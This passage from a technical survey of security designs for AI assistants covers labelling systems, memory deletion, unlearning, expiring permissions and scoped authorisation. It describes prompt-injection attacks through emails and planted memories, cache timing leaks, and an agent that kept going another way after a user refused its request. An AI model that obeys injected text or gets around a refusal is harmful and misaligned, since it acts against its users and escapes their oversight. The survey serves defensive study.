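When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES keeps the label unchanged by storing the data in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model with no tools answer a question about its contents. CaMeL tracks values in a similar way, but in FIDES the planning model can also read a variable's contents partway through a task, which makes the label stricter.

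The form of the isolated model's answer determines how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a short list carries a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. FIDES can include this capacity in the label, so a policy might let the planning model read a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email and still act. For example, the planning model could ask whether Dana wants to meet on Thursday. As with CaMeL's parser, hostile text in the email could at most make the answer wrong.

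Without policy checks, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. Switching to o1, a better model, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss in task completion comes from models that use variables badly.

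These tests left out the limited answers, which most AgentDojo tasks didn't need. They also gave the labels an advantage, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. On a phone, nobody has a list of the attacks in advance.

FIDES tracks only direct flows. Suppose an assistant emails Dana only if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. The email needn't mention the balance, but Dana can learn something about it from whether the email arrives. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because they think closing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

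A later system from the same group at Microsoft tries to interrupt the user less. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, gave the planning model the policies and labels, so that it could look for a plan the policies allow. They called the system PRUDENTIA and measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any human approval. With o3-mini, the rates were:

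- 24.3% when a person had to approve every consequential action
- 35.5% with whole-context labels
- 50.1% with FIDES
- 59.1% with PRUDENTIA

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted text before the model reads it. If an email contains ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so a user who overlooks a hidden instruction has approved that instruction too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would reject actions that came from an attack, though they acknowledge that people tire of prompts.

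### RTBAS

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces over-labelling by hiding the parts of a conversation that don't matter for the next step. Before the main model writes anything, a screener estimates which parts are relevant. In one version the screener is another language model, and in the other it is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of a model's input affects its output.

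RTBAS combines the labels of the relevant parts and removes anything with a stricter label from the model's input. If the user had asked for a bank balance before mentioning Dana, the screener should mark the balance as irrelevant. The model would then write the reply without the balance in its input, and the reply wouldn't need the balance's label. If the next action would still break the policy, RTBAS asks the user.

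The attention-based screener was right 81% of the time on test data. But because RTBAS removes the text that is screened out instead of just ignoring its label, a mistake mostly makes the assistant less useful. The model might lack the busy times it needs, or the user might get an unnecessary question. A small leak still seems possible in principle, because the screener has read the hidden text, and that text could affect what it chooses to hide.

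Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on 629 combinations of tasks and attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy and reduced task completion by less than 2%. A second benchmark tested whether an agent would reveal private data by accident. On all but one task, RTBAS ran the same tool calls without confirmation that an ideal labeller would have allowed.

All of this depends on someone labelling the data correctly and on tools preserving the labels. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send private data in messages and has another tool that returns sent messages as public data. The agent could send the user a secret in a message, then read it back without its private label. An assistant on a phone could do the same with any notes app that doesn't store labels.

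### GAAP

FIDES and PRUDENTIA trust the user's prompt and the planning model, which is a large assumption when the assistant comes from an outside company. GAAP, built by Stanley and colleagues, assumes that an adversary may see everything the model reads and control everything it writes. Under GAAP, the model's supplier counts as an outside party, so it also needs the user's permission before seeing a private item.

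In GAAP, the model writes a plan in a small purpose-built language, and an interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs it. Each private item is labeled with its own name, such as "date of birth" or a file path. Before every call to an outside service, the interpreter checks whether the user has allowed each item in the call to go to that recipient. If there is no record, it prompts the user, who can answer for this one occasion or save the decision.

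GAAP also tracks how data affects a plan's choices. If a plan takes one path when the bank balance is high and another when it is low, every call on either path carries the balance's label. A call that GAAP refuses returns an error with the same label, so the refusal can't leak the balance either. This labeling covers the leak through the email to Dana that FIDES leaves open. GAAP also logs past disclosures, so it can restore the labels when a service returns data the user gave it earlier.

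For the Dana request, GAAP would prompt the user to approve sending the busy times to Dana. If a cloud model wrote the reply, it would also prompt the user to approve sending the thread and the busy times to the supplier. GAAP relies on annotations, short descriptions of what each tool sends and returns, to keep these prompts sensible. Without them, it might prompt the user to approve sharing all their files with everyone reachable by email.

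Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. None made GAAP disclose private data without permission. All seven worked on some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five worked when a second model judged the agent's calls, and five worked against Conseca, where an isolated model writes a policy for each task. Seven attacks are a small sample, but GAAP's result follows from the interpreter's checks and doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

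| Measure | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Model cost for both public benchmarks | $28.25 | $80.78 |

GAAP also completed up to 10% fewer tasks. On the two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so those results show the effect of planning but not of refusals. On their own 20 tasks, which included permission checks, no task failed because labels had spread too far. Across 100 tasks, GAAP prompted the user with an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it couldn't save decisions.

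If Calendar's annotation treats the whole calendar as one item, a user's saved decision to let Dana receive calendar data covers all of it, and anyone who takes over Dana's account can benefit from that permission. GAAP also doesn't protect private data that the user types into the request. It protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from deleting Dana's thread or agreeing to a price.

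### Leaks through permitted outlets

Even with good labels, any outlet allowed to carry private data to an outsider can carry more of it than the task needs. In the tests described earlier, private data got past DelegateGuard in code-review comments, and a disguised key got past ZTAC to a permitted web address.

If the system had tracked every step, the disguised key would still have a label, but the label wouldn't help if the recipient already had permission to receive the key. GAAP's permission covers an item and a recipient, so once the user has allowed the busy times to go to Dana, GAAP doesn't distinguish between sending one free hour and sending the full list.

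Limiting how much information a reply can carry works better against this kind of leak. The wording of the fixed-sentence reply can carry only about four bits, whether they describe Thursday, the thread or something the assistant read earlier. The reply's timing could carry a little more, for instance if the assistant waited an extra minute before replying. Lampson's remedy of controlling covert channels would mean sending replies on a fixed schedule.

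### Deciding what may leave

The reply to Dana is private under the strict labels because it is based partly on the user's calendar. Someone has to decide that "I'm free at two" may go to Dana anyway, a decision security researchers call declassification.

Costa and colleagues use the user's request to decide whether data may be released. If the planning model decided to send a message before it had read any untrusted text, FIDES can treat the release as intended, even if the recipient isn't on the data's list of readers. This is a form of robust declassification, and it prevents a hostile email from causing the release. It suits the Dana request well, because the user asked the assistant to offer a free time, and Dana's text can stay in a variable.

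It also assumes that the model interpreted the request correctly. Suppose the user says, "Tell Dana why I can't make Thursday," and the calendar entry is "clinic, 2 pm". The user might want Dana to know about the clinic, or might expect the assistant to say something vague. Both replies come from the same trusted request and calendar entry, so their labels are identical even though only one reply mentions the clinic.

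Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether private information should be released often depends on the situation. They have the user approve individual calls instead. GAAP's saved permissions need less of the user's attention, but they can't distinguish a reply that mentions the clinic from one that gives a vague excuse when both have the same label. Another model could read the two replies and choose, but tests by Stanley and colleagues show that attacks can get past a judging model.

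A person who sees the finished reply can notice the word "clinic" and remove it, but can't tell whether the assistant offered two o'clock instead of half past two as a signal about the bank balance. To prevent such a signal, the device would have to choose the time itself, for example by always offering the first free slot.

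## Why revoking access does not remove what was learned

Suppose Dana's thread mentions that Dana is having an operation on the 14th. After the assistant replies, the powerbox revokes its three references, but the assistant may still have a record of the operation.

Revocation guarantees only that later calls will fail. The assistant may still retain what earlier calls returned, so revocation works best for information that soon goes out of date. For example, knowing when someone is busy on Thursday is of little use by Friday, but Dana may want an operation kept private for years.

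A PDF viewer rarely needs to keep a file's contents after losing access to it, but people want an assistant to remember things. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of AI agents that work for several people, memory raised task completeness by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which information reached people who shouldn't see it, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

An assistant can retain information in six places, which the table lists roughly from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived.

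| Store | What it keeps | What it can mix | How to delete or separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The exact text of a session | Everything the instance has read | Start a new instance |
| Prompt cache | Calculations from recent prompts | Different users' prompts, if they share a cache | Let it expire; give each user or instance its own cache |
| Written memory | Facts and summaries the model wrote | Several applications' data in one note | Delete the note and everything based on it |
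| Embeddings | Numbers that represent the text of notes | All notes in one search index | Remove the numbers and rebuild the index |
| Adapter | Extra weights trained for one user or purpose | All its training examples | Discard the whole adapter |
| Model's weights | Patterns and some passages from training | Many people's data | Retrain the model; unlearning is unreliable |

### Context and prompt caches

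Starting a new instance removes Dana's thread from the model's input, though the supplier may still have a transcript. In a long session, the harness may also replace older text with a summary, which can remain as a written memory after the session ends.

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. If two prompts begin with the same text, a prompt cache lets the server reuse its calculations for that part, so the second answer starts sooner. When users share a cache, an attacker can send a guess and infer from a fast response that somebody else recently sent the same text.

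*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) detected caching at eight of the 17 companies whose model services it tested in September and October 2024. At seven of the eight, unrelated customers shared a cache. At least five companies made changes after the researchers reported the problem.

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured a delay of 149.6 milliseconds before the first word when the beginning of the prompt was not cached, and 32.8 milliseconds when it was. Guessing a whole private sentence from this timing difference is usually impractical. But if an application always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by a number, an attacker who knows that wording can test a particular account with one request. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference nearly disappears for small models and on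 busy servers.

A server can prevent these matches by mixing a secret value for each user into the cache's lookup keys. Separating a user's Mail instance from their Bank instance would require a different value for each instance. Isolation also loses some of the savings from caching. CacheSolidarity isolates only text with suspicious reuse, and achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than isolating every user. Addagada proposes adding the secret value only where prompts start to differ, which should keep about 93% of the benefit, but tested this defence only in simulation. Secret values don't work for caches that return a stored answer to a similar question, which need a separate search index for each user.

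### Written memory and embeddings

A memory system such as Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from conversations, stores them, and adds relevant ones to later prompts. The model then writes new memories based partly on the old ones. A fact from Dana's email can end up in a summary of the week, and later in a profile of the user's friends, alongside facts from Calendar and Bank.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested what remains after a user asks an assistant with stored memories to forget something. The researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a model write memories from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave all the stored files and current encryption keys to an attacker, who recovered 70 of the secrets. When each item had its own encryption key and the system destroyed the keys of the deleted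 messages, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the information into other memories. The researchers also found that Mem0's delete operation writes the deleted memory's text into a history table.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original record left about as much of its information in the summary as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from the remaining records, deleting the summary, and replacing it with a redaction marker each worked.

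To search its notes, the memory system keeps a further copy of them as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. When a note is deleted, many indexes only mark its entry as deleted and leave the numbers in the file. In a smaller test by Ameur and colleagues, the attacker used these leftover numbers to pick the right sentence out of 100 candidates for 26 of 35 secrets.

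Even deleting every copy of a secret may not be enough, because the assistant can work it out again from other messages. If the user's messages mention a lift to the hospital, a week of leave for Dana and flowers on the 15th, the operation is easy to guess. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) tests this with 456 secrets, each supported by several messages that don't reveal it individually. After the message stating a secret and everything derived from it were deleted, models given the remaining evidence still recovered 85–99% of the secrets. When a model chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, 39–76% were still recovered, although deleting the right three to five would have been enough.

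Asking the assistant a question is a poor test of whether it has forgotten something, because a different question might find what the first one missed. In one memory system, ordinary questions recovered only 57–60% of the secrets after the first deletion, while a reader given all the surviving evidence recovered 96–99%.

Deciding how much to delete is hard. *HEAMS* (2026) instructs a model to select for deletion the memories that state or repeat the fact, and to keep those that only share its topic. This protects useful memories, but it would also keep the ones about the lift, the leave and the flowers.

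Some systems can't properly carry out a request to forget. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), the memory system A-MEM could overwrite a note but not delete it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that Graphiti marks outdated records with an expiry time but still returns them by default. A model that receives an old permission this way may act on it.

### Planted memories

Memory can also preserve a prompt injection. A stranger's email might make the assistant record that the user wants all invoices copied to a certain address. If the user later revokes the assistant's access to Mail, the false preference stays in memory, and the assistant may act on it the next time it handles an invoice.

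*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested each stage of such an attack on six models. When models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the planted memories meant to influence its later actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. In later tasks on a related subject, the memory system retrieved planted memories 94–98% of the time, and the retrieved memories changed the models' behaviour in 60–89% of tests. In unrelated tasks, it retrieved them only 13–18% of the time. With a separate memory manager, the complete attack succeeded in 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

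These planted memories undermine the separation between instances. In the earlier count, using a fresh instance to pay a bill kept the number of source-outlet pairs at three. If that instance loads memories written while the assistant was answering Dana, the thread and the busy times can influence the payment too, and the number returns to five. With a shared memory, every source the assistant has ever read can influence every outlet it gets later.

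*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks in which hostile text appeared only once. Some sequences used a single memory across banking, travel and office work. All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees.

Defences work best before the model stores anything. Pulipaka and colleagues found that optimized warnings cut the share of planted preferences and beliefs stored by Kimi-K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warnings raised it to 64.6%. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that a similar defence for OpenClaw and Claude Code gave limited protection once a malicious instruction was in memory. Someone then has to find the planted memory and anything the model has since written because of it.

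### Adapters and weights

A supplier can also train a model on a user's data. The cheapest way is to leave the main model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. With an adapter trained on the user's sent mail, the model might write in the user's style.

Adapters can reveal something about their training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular text had been used to train one. The attack scored 0.775 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Getting the text itself is much harder. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models with adapters copied almost no training text, and far less than when training changed all the weights. An attacker might therefore find out that Dana's email was in the training data without being able to reproduce it.

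Adapters are also easy to delete. Apple lets developers train adapters for the model built into its devices and package them as separate files. Deleting the file removes what the adapter learned, provided no other copies exist and the training data is gone too. But nobody can remove just Dana's email from an adapter, so the supplier has to delete the whole adapter and train a new one without that email.

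A separate adapter for each application would let the user discard what the assistant learned from Mail and keep the rest. According to the developer's guide *Training Custom Adapters*, an adapter for Apple's model takes up about 160 megabytes, so ten would need about 1.6 gigabytes. Training an adapter takes hours, and developers have to retrain it whenever Apple updates the main model. Separate adapters also can't learn patterns that involve two applications.

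If the supplier trains the main model on users' data, there is no file to discard. Retraining without one person's data is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

Many unlearning methods change each weight only slightly, and compressing the model can undo the unlearning. To fit a model on a phone, developers often round its weights to 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes a typical weight in an 8-billion-weight model by about 0.000001, while the levels are about 0.00084 apart. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) found that over 99.9% of weights did, and that more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge came back in some settings.

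In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods for making a model forget content, using an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits restored forgotten content. No method achieved thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to rounding all at once.

Newer unlearning methods withstand rounding better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten material after 4-bit rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that rounded models still reproduced little of the forgotten text word for word, but on news articles their score for knowledge of the content rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. The rounding problem may be solvable, but a user still can't check that a supplier's model has forgotten Dana's operation. It is safer never to train a shared model on what an assistant reads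 through its references.

### When applications can share a model

Several applications can safely use one model if its weights stay fixed and each request has its own context. The model's output then depends only on the weights, that context and any random choices, so nothing from Mail can affect an answer to Bank.

According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), Android's built-in model service, AICore, isolates each request, processes requests from one application at a time, and keeps no record of inputs or outputs. An application might still notice from a delay that another one is using the model, but this reveals very little. Google's duty to open on-device models to rivals therefore doesn't have to create a channel between applications.

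A channel exists between two requests when the first can change something that affects the second. A shared memory or an adapter trained on several applications' data can carry the content itself, while a shared cache normally reveals only whether somebody has already sent a certain text.

### Separate instances

The simplest remedy is to use a new instance for each task and discard it afterwards, with no memory carried over. All the instances can use the same fixed weights, so the phone needs only one copy of the model. The main extra computing work is processing the standing instructions again for each instance with an isolated cache. Based on Addagada's measurement, this would add about a tenth of a second for instructions of roughly 2,100 words and word fragments.

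The bigger drawback is the loss of usefulness. If Dana writes "same place as last time?", a new instance has no record of the place. If each application had its own instance with separate memory, the email instance would have a record of earlier emails but couldn't connect them with the calendar.

Dividing up a memory can also make it hard to interpret. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note that "she" began weekly therapy. An earlier note identifies her as the girlfriend of a man called Troy. If the two notes are in different partitions, the model may attribute the therapy to the wrong person.

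Some people already divide their assistants' memory by hand. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled users who keep separate accounts or personas so that something they disclosed for one task won't affect all their other conversations. They considered it acceptable for an assistant to bring up a disclosure relevant to the current task, and more acceptable if the assistant said where the information came from.

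### Memories as objects with their own references

A less drastic remedy is to store each memory as an object and give each instance references only to the memories it needs. When the user writes to Dana again, the powerbox could provide the restaurant note but not notes based on Bank. For revocation to work, the device also has to record each note's sources.

Linera, the system Ameur and colleagues built, enforces this with encryption. Every original message has its own key. When the model writes a note, Linera computes the note's key from the keys of everything the model could see at that moment, together with a secret value for the note itself:

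note's key = H(key of source 1, key of source 2, …, note's secret value)

Here H is a function that can't be run backwards. If the user asks to forget Dana's message, Linera destroys the means of computing that message's key. Nobody can then compute the key of any note based on the message, or of any note based on those notes. Copies in old backups also become unreadable, so Linera doesn't have to find them. In the test with 71 secrets, the attacker recovered none. The same step could remove a planted memory and the notes based on it, once the user had identified the email that caused them.

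The disadvantage is that Linera also erases notes that have nothing to do with the secret, because it treats everything in the model's context as a source. If a note has f source messages and the user forgets a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the note is about

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

If the user has the assistant forget 1% of messages, a note based on four messages has about a 4% chance of being erased, and a note based on 100 has a 63% chance. In the tests, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of notes when the model summarized whole conversations, but only 3.8% when it took notes from four messages at a time.

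With whole-conversation summaries, the model's accuracy score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages restored it to 27.9 but required one model call for each affected conversation. Short notes avoid most of this loss but need more calls from the start. In a test with a smaller model, taking notes from four messages at a time required 214 short calls instead of 38 long ones and produced better answers.

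Ameur and colleagues also tried recording only the three sources most similar to each note. This preserved many more notes, but with whole-conversation summaries it leaked the subjects of 13 of the 71 secrets.

Linera can't erase what the model's weights contain, copies made before the request, or the same information in other messages. It doesn't solve the problem Zhang and colleagues found, because the messages about the lift and the flowers don't derive from the one about the operation. It also doesn't bind a supplier whose server has already received the thread, so the notes and keys would have to stay on the phone, and a cloud model would have to keep no copy.

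### Grants that expire

Revocation also has to happen at the right time. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines eight coding agents in commercial use and describes how approvals can carry over from one task to the next. An attacker can exploit this with a series of harmless tasks whose approvals together permit a harmful action.

PORTICO, the system mentioned earlier that withdraws permissions after each subtask, is meant to prevent this. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that is editing one file and finds it must also edit a second. PORTICO checks a prewritten contract that lists the extra permissions the agent may request, then issues a temporary handle for the second file. Once the relevant tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to use it again. The model can't extend or end a permission by writing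 that the subtask is unfinished or complete, because PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the user's approval or the result of a test that PORTICO itself started.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks in one test. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. This mainly confirms that the mechanism works as intended, since withdrawal was the only difference.

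The more informative result is that agents completed fewer tasks with PORTICO. On a larger set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185, compared with 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permissions. In a further test on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42, compared with all 42 when permissions never expired. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents failed to request new ones.

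For the Dana request, the three references would end at the trusted event, when Mail confirmed that it had sent the reply. To keep Dana's operation out of the next task, the phone would also have to discard the instance and save no note based on the thread, unless the user wanted one.

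## Who sets the scope when the request is in ordinary language

A capability system enforces a grant, but something else has to determine what the grant contains. This was fairly easy for the Dana request, because the user mentioned one person and one day. Suppose instead that an airline has moved the user's flight, and the user says, "Sort out my trip." Here the user has named no objects. The user might want the assistant to find the new departure time, change the hotel booking, warn a colleague who is driving to the airport, and pay a €40 fee. Or the user might only want a summary of the changes.

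Before the device can issue any references, some component has to work out which operations the request calls for and which objects they may touch. If that component is a language model, then authority is granted by a learned system too, and a wrong grant will pass every later check. The bounds described earlier still hold once the device has issued the references, but until then the tightest provable bound on the assistant includes everything the granting model could grant.

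| Who or what sets the scope | What happens with the trip | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user picks items | The user selects the airline's email, the hotel booking, a contact and a payment card | The user does much of the work they wanted to hand over |
| The user approves prompts | The assistant asks before it reads email, changes the booking or pays | The user approves without reading, or the prompt omits an effect |
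| Fixed rules apply | An existing rule allows booking changes and caps payments at €50 | Nobody wrote a rule for this situation |
| A model writes a policy | A model lists the operations and values the assistant may use | The model misreads the request or lacks a fact it needs |

### Picking items and writing rules

When the user picks items through a powerbox, the choice itself grants access, so the request doesn't have to be translated into permissions. This works well when the user already knows which items the assistant needs. For the trip, the user may not remember whether the hotel's confirmation is in an email or in a travel application, and finding out is part of the assistant's job.

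Fixed rules don't need the user's attention. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules about the tool's name and arguments. An organisation, a developer and a user can each add permanent rules in order of priority, and a lower-priority rule can't permit what a higher one forbids. On ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, handwritten rules reduced successful attacks to zero.

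Unlike a phone, though, a benchmark has a known set of tools and tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes writing such rules by hand, and that the guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete. Fixed rules are more useful as an outer limit, such as a cap on payments, than as a way to choose the right hotel booking.

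### What people do with approval prompts

Most current agents ask for approval as they work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

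*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and not necessarily trust in the agent. A system that learned a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore learn to grant permissions that the user approved only because they were tired.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One practitioner in the study turned down several requests, and the agent continued another way, so the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. An object-capability system makes a refusal harder to get around, but only if the assistant has no other reference that allows the same effect. If the user refuses access to a payment card, for example, the assistant may still be able to pay through an airline account with a saved card.

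The usual alternative is to let software review the agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a survey by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and automated review they can't inspect. Automated review can also fail when a request is ambiguous, as "Sort out my trip" is. The paper cites AmPermBench, a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority.

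### Effects beyond the approved action

Even a user who reads every prompt may not learn what they are approving. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records for coding agents with what the recorded actions did. In one case, an agent asked to install a project's software packages. The record named the command exactly, but the installation also ran a script and wrote a file. In another, a call to a documentation tool also used the network. The paper defines approval laundering as a case where the record correctly identifies an action but omits an effect of the process that action starts.

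They sorted effects into six kinds, such as writing files and using the network, and counted the records that omitted at least one.

| Information considered | All 111 records | 11 runs on real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the record states | 40 | 10 |
| Also what such commands normally do | 17 | 2 |
| Also the project's configuration files | 13 | 0 |

Much of the missing information was therefore available before the action ran. Most of the records came from purpose-built test cases, so the study doesn't show that 40 people were misled. Zhang and colleagues had evidence of an actual approval in only eight of the 40 cases, and none of those eight met their full standard for linking the approval to what happened.

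They also prove that a reviewer who sees only the record cannot be guaranteed to decide every case correctly. Suppose two projects use the same command, `npm run build`. In one, the command runs a script that writes a file, and the reviewer should allow it. In the other, the script also contacts a server, and the reviewer should refuse it. Because the reviewer sees the same command in both cases, no rule can guarantee both decisions.

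The obvious fix is to predict an action's effects and include them in the approval prompt. In 17 new workflows, this reduced the number of missing effects from ten to three. But the policy that used these predictions required additional approval in 17 of 18 cases, including nine where the action had no effect beyond what the command implied. A stricter rule required it in only seven cases, but of the seven cases where the command did leave out an effect, it missed two. Predicting effects can therefore make prompts more informative but also more frequent, which worsens approval fatigue.

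These results come from coding agents, but a phone could have the same problem. The prompt "Confirm the new hotel booking" might describe an action that also charges a saved card and sends the user's passport number to another company. In Miller's terms, the prompt describes a permission, while the consequences depend on authority. A narrow reference to the "confirm" operation has the same weakness unless someone has established what else that operation triggers.

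### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a model for only part of the translation from request to permissions. The assistant's model turns the request into a plan, which is a list of proposed calls. Ordinary code then calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, prompts the user to approve any new ones, and checks each call. The permissions are OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail let outside programs request.

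Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation doesn't always give the smallest total. Suppose a plan needs operations a and b, and the service offers three scopes that otherwise don't overlap:

- Scope P allows a and four other operations.
- Scope Q allows b and five others.
- Scope R allows a, b and seven others.

P and Q are the narrowest scopes for a and b, but together they allow 11 operations, while R allows only nine. Such choices are common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy. MiniScope sets a variable xᵥ to 1 for each scope v it selects and to 0 for the rest, then minimizes

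Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

while making sure that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

This cost depends on a judgement about what matters. If R let the assistant delete a calendar and P and Q didn't, many people would prefer P and Q. Neither choice contains the other, so there is no single "least" privilege. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost measures, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. It also notes that cases were discarded from another benchmark, ToolPrivBench, when it was unclear which option carried more privilege, so tests of this kind may leave out the hardest choices.

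Zhu and colleagues also tested how well language models choose scopes. Each model received a finished plan and the list of scopes, so it didn't have to interpret the user's request. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and open-weight models 20–34%. The commercial models rarely granted too little, except for Outlook's mail and calendar, where the scope names are misleading. They more often granted too much. The table shows the number of operations each model's grants allowed, divided by the number MiniScope's allowed.

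| Model | One operation | Several operations in one application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |

The trip belongs in the last column, where every model had its worst result or close to it. With a minimum of about 30 operations, a ratio of 1.47 means about 14 unnecessary ones. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The requests were synthetic, and "too much" here means more than MiniScope's own cost measure would allow.

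People who build assistants make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues found six over-privileged connectors, which link ChatGPT or Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, but its tools needed only 32. Its interface described it as read-only, but the scopes allowed it to change and delete emails.

MiniScope's main weakness is that it calculates the least privilege for the assistant's plan, which an attacker can change. In one example, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The changed plan needs permission to delete messages, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. But if the instruction had been to send a copy to a stranger, the existing permission to send would have covered it.

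Zhu and colleagues considered limiting each permission to a particular recipient or file, but made this optional because approving so many details could overwhelm people. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the share of requests that needed confirmation ranged from 18% to 60% across simulated users. A user can also choose "Always allow", and someone who does so every time eventually gives the assistant broad, standing permission.

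### Progent

A language model can also write Progent's policy for each task. It writes the first version from the user's request, before reading any outside text. CaMeL's planner also writes its plan at this stage, but Progent can change its policy during the task.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy lets the agent search only for Alice's email with that subject.
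2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack, and this addition needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name, and Progent applies this restriction automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a tool for sending email, the proposal again needs approval.

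Progent uses ordinary code to compare each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The model can still make mistakes, but it can't automatically expand the agent's permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticised Progent because hostile text could lead it to loosen its own rules. The revised version addresses that criticism with this check.

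| Setting | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, every addition approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every addition | 0% |

Progent's main result, the 1.0% figure, doesn't test the guarantee about additions, because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every addition to simulate a careless user. It mostly measures how well the model wrote the rules. They also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so the result is more informative about what an agent does than about what it reads.

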